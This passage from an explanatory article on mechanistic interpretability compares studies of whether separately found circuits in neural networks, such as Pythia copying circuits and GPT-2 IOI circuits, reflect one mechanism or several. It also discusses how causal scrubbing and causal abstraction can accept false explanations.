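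Networks trained separately on the same task can differ in how many units carry the answer. *Same behavior, different mechanism* examined 30 recurrent networks that all track perfectly whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. The smallest set that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in 19 and four in the remaining one.

Two descriptions of one algorithm can also look like rivals. One researcher might report that $s$ counts the ones, and another that $s$ signals "A or B". Both are right about P, but the second is coarser because it treats the values 1 and 2 alike.

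A third possibility is that two subgraphs carry out the same computation. In the XOR network with four fitting formulas, two first-layer neurons both compute "A or B", and the formula fits with either one. Two researchers who each found a different one of these neurons would report different circuits but the same algorithm.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different subgraphs in language models imply different computations. They used a copying task that requires the same rule whether the words are common or rare, with four word-frequency bands matched for word length. From each of the five Pythia models, they extracted three circuits per band and three for the mixed condition, each using a fresh sample, for a total of 75 circuits.

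Circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard overlap between 0.37 and 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits from separate samples of the same band overlapped only slightly more, by 0.013 to 0.032.

The researchers then looked at edges that ACDC selected in only one condition. If these edges were specialised for rare words, adding them to the edges common to all conditions should help mainly with rare words. But in the largest model, adding them gave a gain of 76 percentage points on their own condition and 73 points on the others. Across models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on their own. Adding the same number of random edges gave a gain of only 1 to 3 points.

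Edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges selected in all five recovered only 14% to 67% in those models. The circuits therefore share most of the edges needed for this accuracy, but a single search may replace some of them with others. Edges shared by most conditions were also sufficient in a smaller study of subject-verb agreement.

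Whole circuits transferred less evenly than these averages suggest. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but those from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On subject-verb agreement, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, so it probably isn't a general effect of word frequency.

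They also replaced the internal state at the last position with the state from a prompt in another band. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked about equally well. This is limited evidence for a shared mechanism because the swaps worked best at late layers, such as layer 11 of 12 and layer 23 of 24, where the model has probably already found the answer. The swaps show that the answer has the same format in every band, but different computations could have produced it.

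### Would the test have noticed two mechanisms?

To find out, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task designed to require two different mechanisms. The first token determines whether the model has to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned to do both. In six of these, ablating the later attention heads impaired only copying, and ablating the later MLP layers impaired only the memorised answers.

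In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect two separate mechanisms when they use different kinds of components, but this control doesn't show that the method would detect subtler differences in a pretrained model.

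For word frequency, the test could reliably detect (with 80% power) an advantage on a circuit's own band of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The band-specific edges showed an advantage of about that size, 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resample ablation, because it was no longer significant under zero or mean ablation.

That explanation is doubtful. Under zero ablation, the larger models hardly worked, which left little room for an advantage. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, but too uncertain to be significant. Slight specialisation remains possible. The study also doesn't cover differences between token positions or between features within a component.

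The model is unlikely to contain several complete and separate copies of the mechanism, because removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. The researchers also say that their results don't establish that the model has several independent pathways.

### Why Mahale reached the opposite conclusion

Mahale tested the same idea on IOI circuits found with different settings, and argues that they are not interchangeable. He compared which prompts each circuit got right, using Cohen's kappa:

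$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts, with unrelated errors, agree on 82% of them ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), and kappa is zero. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015. Knowing which prompts one circuit got right was almost no help in predicting which ones another would.

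The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of words | Seven analysis settings |
| Model and task | Five Pythia models, copying | GPT-2 small, IOI |
| Main search method | ACDC with one threshold per model | Gradient-based methods with many circuit sizes |
| How well the circuits worked | At least 80% of the model's accuracy above 70 million parameters | Average accuracy from 51% to 95%, depending on size |
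| Main comparison | Accuracy on other conditions | Being right on the same prompts |

Much of the contrast probably comes from differences in circuit quality. A third of Mahale's circuits have only 10 edges, and circuits of that size were right about half the time, which is what guessing between two names would achieve. Two circuits that both fail at the task will give unrelated answers, whatever mechanism the model uses. Gradient-based searches also did badly in the copying study, where the circuits they found, when as small as ACDC's, reached at most 15% accuracy in the models above 70 million parameters.

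How similar the circuits appear also depends on the measure. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in those models. At the circuits' average accuracies, circuits with unrelated errors would agree on roughly 77% to 91%, so kappa may also have been near zero for their circuits. The circuits transfer well because they are nearly always right, and their few errors may depend on minor edges.

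Mahale's result is most informative for medium-sized circuits, which do much better than guessing but still fail on many prompts. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, so the circuits' failures overlapped little more than expected by chance. This is evidence against the circuits being interchangeable only if they were all tested on the same prompts with the same ablation, because changing either can alter the answers even when the circuit stays the same.

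### Testing what a component does

Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction can narrow the choice between explanations because they test a component's claimed role as well as its location. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a role by swapping activations between inputs that should be equivalent for the component.

The claim that $s$ in network P carries "A or B" implies that the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equivalent for $s$. If we run P on (1, 0) but give $s$ its value from (1, 1), the output rises from 1 to 2. The claim passes if any output above 0.5 counts as true, because the answer is still right. If the exact output matters, the claim fails, and only the finer claim that $s$ counts the ones passes. For the IOI circuit, a similar test would give a name mover its activation from a prompt with the same names in the same order but a different place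 and object.

Causal abstraction requires the network to respond to interventions as the proposed algorithm does. In an interchange intervention, the researcher sets a variable in the algorithm and the matching activation in the network to their values from another input, then checks whether both give the same answer. For example, suppose P runs on (0, 0) but $s$ is given its value from (1, 0). If $s$ carries "A or B", the output should change to 1, and it does. If $s$ carried "A and B", its value would be the same for both inputs and the output shouldn't change, so the change in output rules out that role. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions for which the algorithm and network agree.

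Swaps of this kind also eliminate some explanations in the XOR example. In one circuit, half of the 24 interpretations assign the "not both" gate to a particular neuron, but the interchange tests on the same network always put that step in a different one. (The interchange tests used the whole network, so the comparison isn't exact.)

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an algorithm and a network can match exactly under corresponding interventions without showing where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Constructive abstraction, a stricter form of agreement, therefore assigns each of those variables its own separate group of the network's variables.

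### How false accounts pass

Causal scrubbing can't reject an explanation that claims too much detail. Suppose someone says that $s$ records which of the two inputs is 1. Under that claim, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) aren't equivalent, so the test never swaps them. The claim passes, even though $s$ has the same value for both.

Errors can also cancel. If we scrub $s$ as "A or B" by drawing at random from the three equivalent inputs, P's output rises by an average of 1/3 on (0, 1) and on (1, 0), and falls by an average of 2/3 on (1, 1). The average output over all four inputs doesn't change, so a test that measures only that average would miss these errors.

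In causal abstraction, false positives usually come from the map between the network and the algorithm. A learned direction can act through a normally dormant route, as in the subspace illusion. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps more flexible than the usual rotations find spurious variables. In one case, the subject's gender seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

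Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that:

1. the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
2. different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
3. every answer is reachable from some activation at every layer;
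4. the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables;
5. the network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means the map can recover the input from an activation, and so compute the value each variable of the algorithm should have. The third assumption guarantees that some activation leads to the required answer after a swap. The map can produce that activation, in which case it is performing the computation credited to the network.

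The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so the team also ran experiments. They used an IOI algorithm with one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver's name came first or second in the opening. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised Pythia models perfectly on held-out prompts, although these models can't do IOI. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect fit throughout training, including long before the model could do the task. A linear map gave a nearly perfect fit only in the fully trained model.

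This is strong evidence that we can learn little about a network from a perfect score with a flexible map. It doesn't undermine tests on whole attention heads, which use no learned map. Scores from linear maps are more informative than scores from nonlinear ones, because linear maps gave high scores only after the model had learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues argue that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't justify allowing only linear maps, and some networks may store variables nonlinearly.

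*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks have clearly nonlinear representations, but it reports no known case of a causal variable represented this way in a pretrained large language model. Until someone finds one, linear maps are a reasonable default. Running the same map on an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from the map itself.

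### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers want a method that can return only one explanation. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) argues that interpretability needs basic units that are provably identifiable, so that a circuit reflects the trained model and not the procedure used to find it. It treats the transformer's layers as successive steps of a dynamical system and breaks that system into characteristic modes.

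A proof of this kind shows that the answer is unique for a given set of units and assumptions. Another choice of units could have its own proof and a different unique answer. Choosing the smallest circuit has a similar weakness. Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra node should disqualify an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments, selecting for simplicity didn't leave a single explanation.

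A pragmatic alternative is to accept several explanations if they predict and control the model equally well. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This approach works well for someone who only wants to steer a known behaviour.

The randomly initialised Pythia models are the best argument against treating every circuit that fits as a separate mechanism. A nonlinear map predicted and controlled their output perfectly on held-out prompts, yet the explanation described a computation that the models weren't doing. Explanations that make the same predictions on every test so far can also make different predictions for new inputs.

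Others would keep the existing tests and add more. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all the network's internal states and give a reason for each component it leaves out. They also point to a proposal to judge explanations by many complementary criteria, as neuroscientists do. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search, keeping the edges found most often, and testing each circuit on the other conditions.

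The main difficulty is choosing the criteria and deciding how much each one counts. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an older dispute about probes. A more powerful probe finds more information, but it may have learned that information itself rather than read it from the network. Researchers proposed several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on one. A long list of criteria could also reject every explanation or accept several.

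Still, further tests can sometimes show that circuits that look like rivals are parts of the same mechanism. In the XOR network, the two neurons that carry "A or B" each fit the same formula. Swapping either one alone changes the output as the formula predicts, so both take part in the computation, and an account that includes only one is incomplete.
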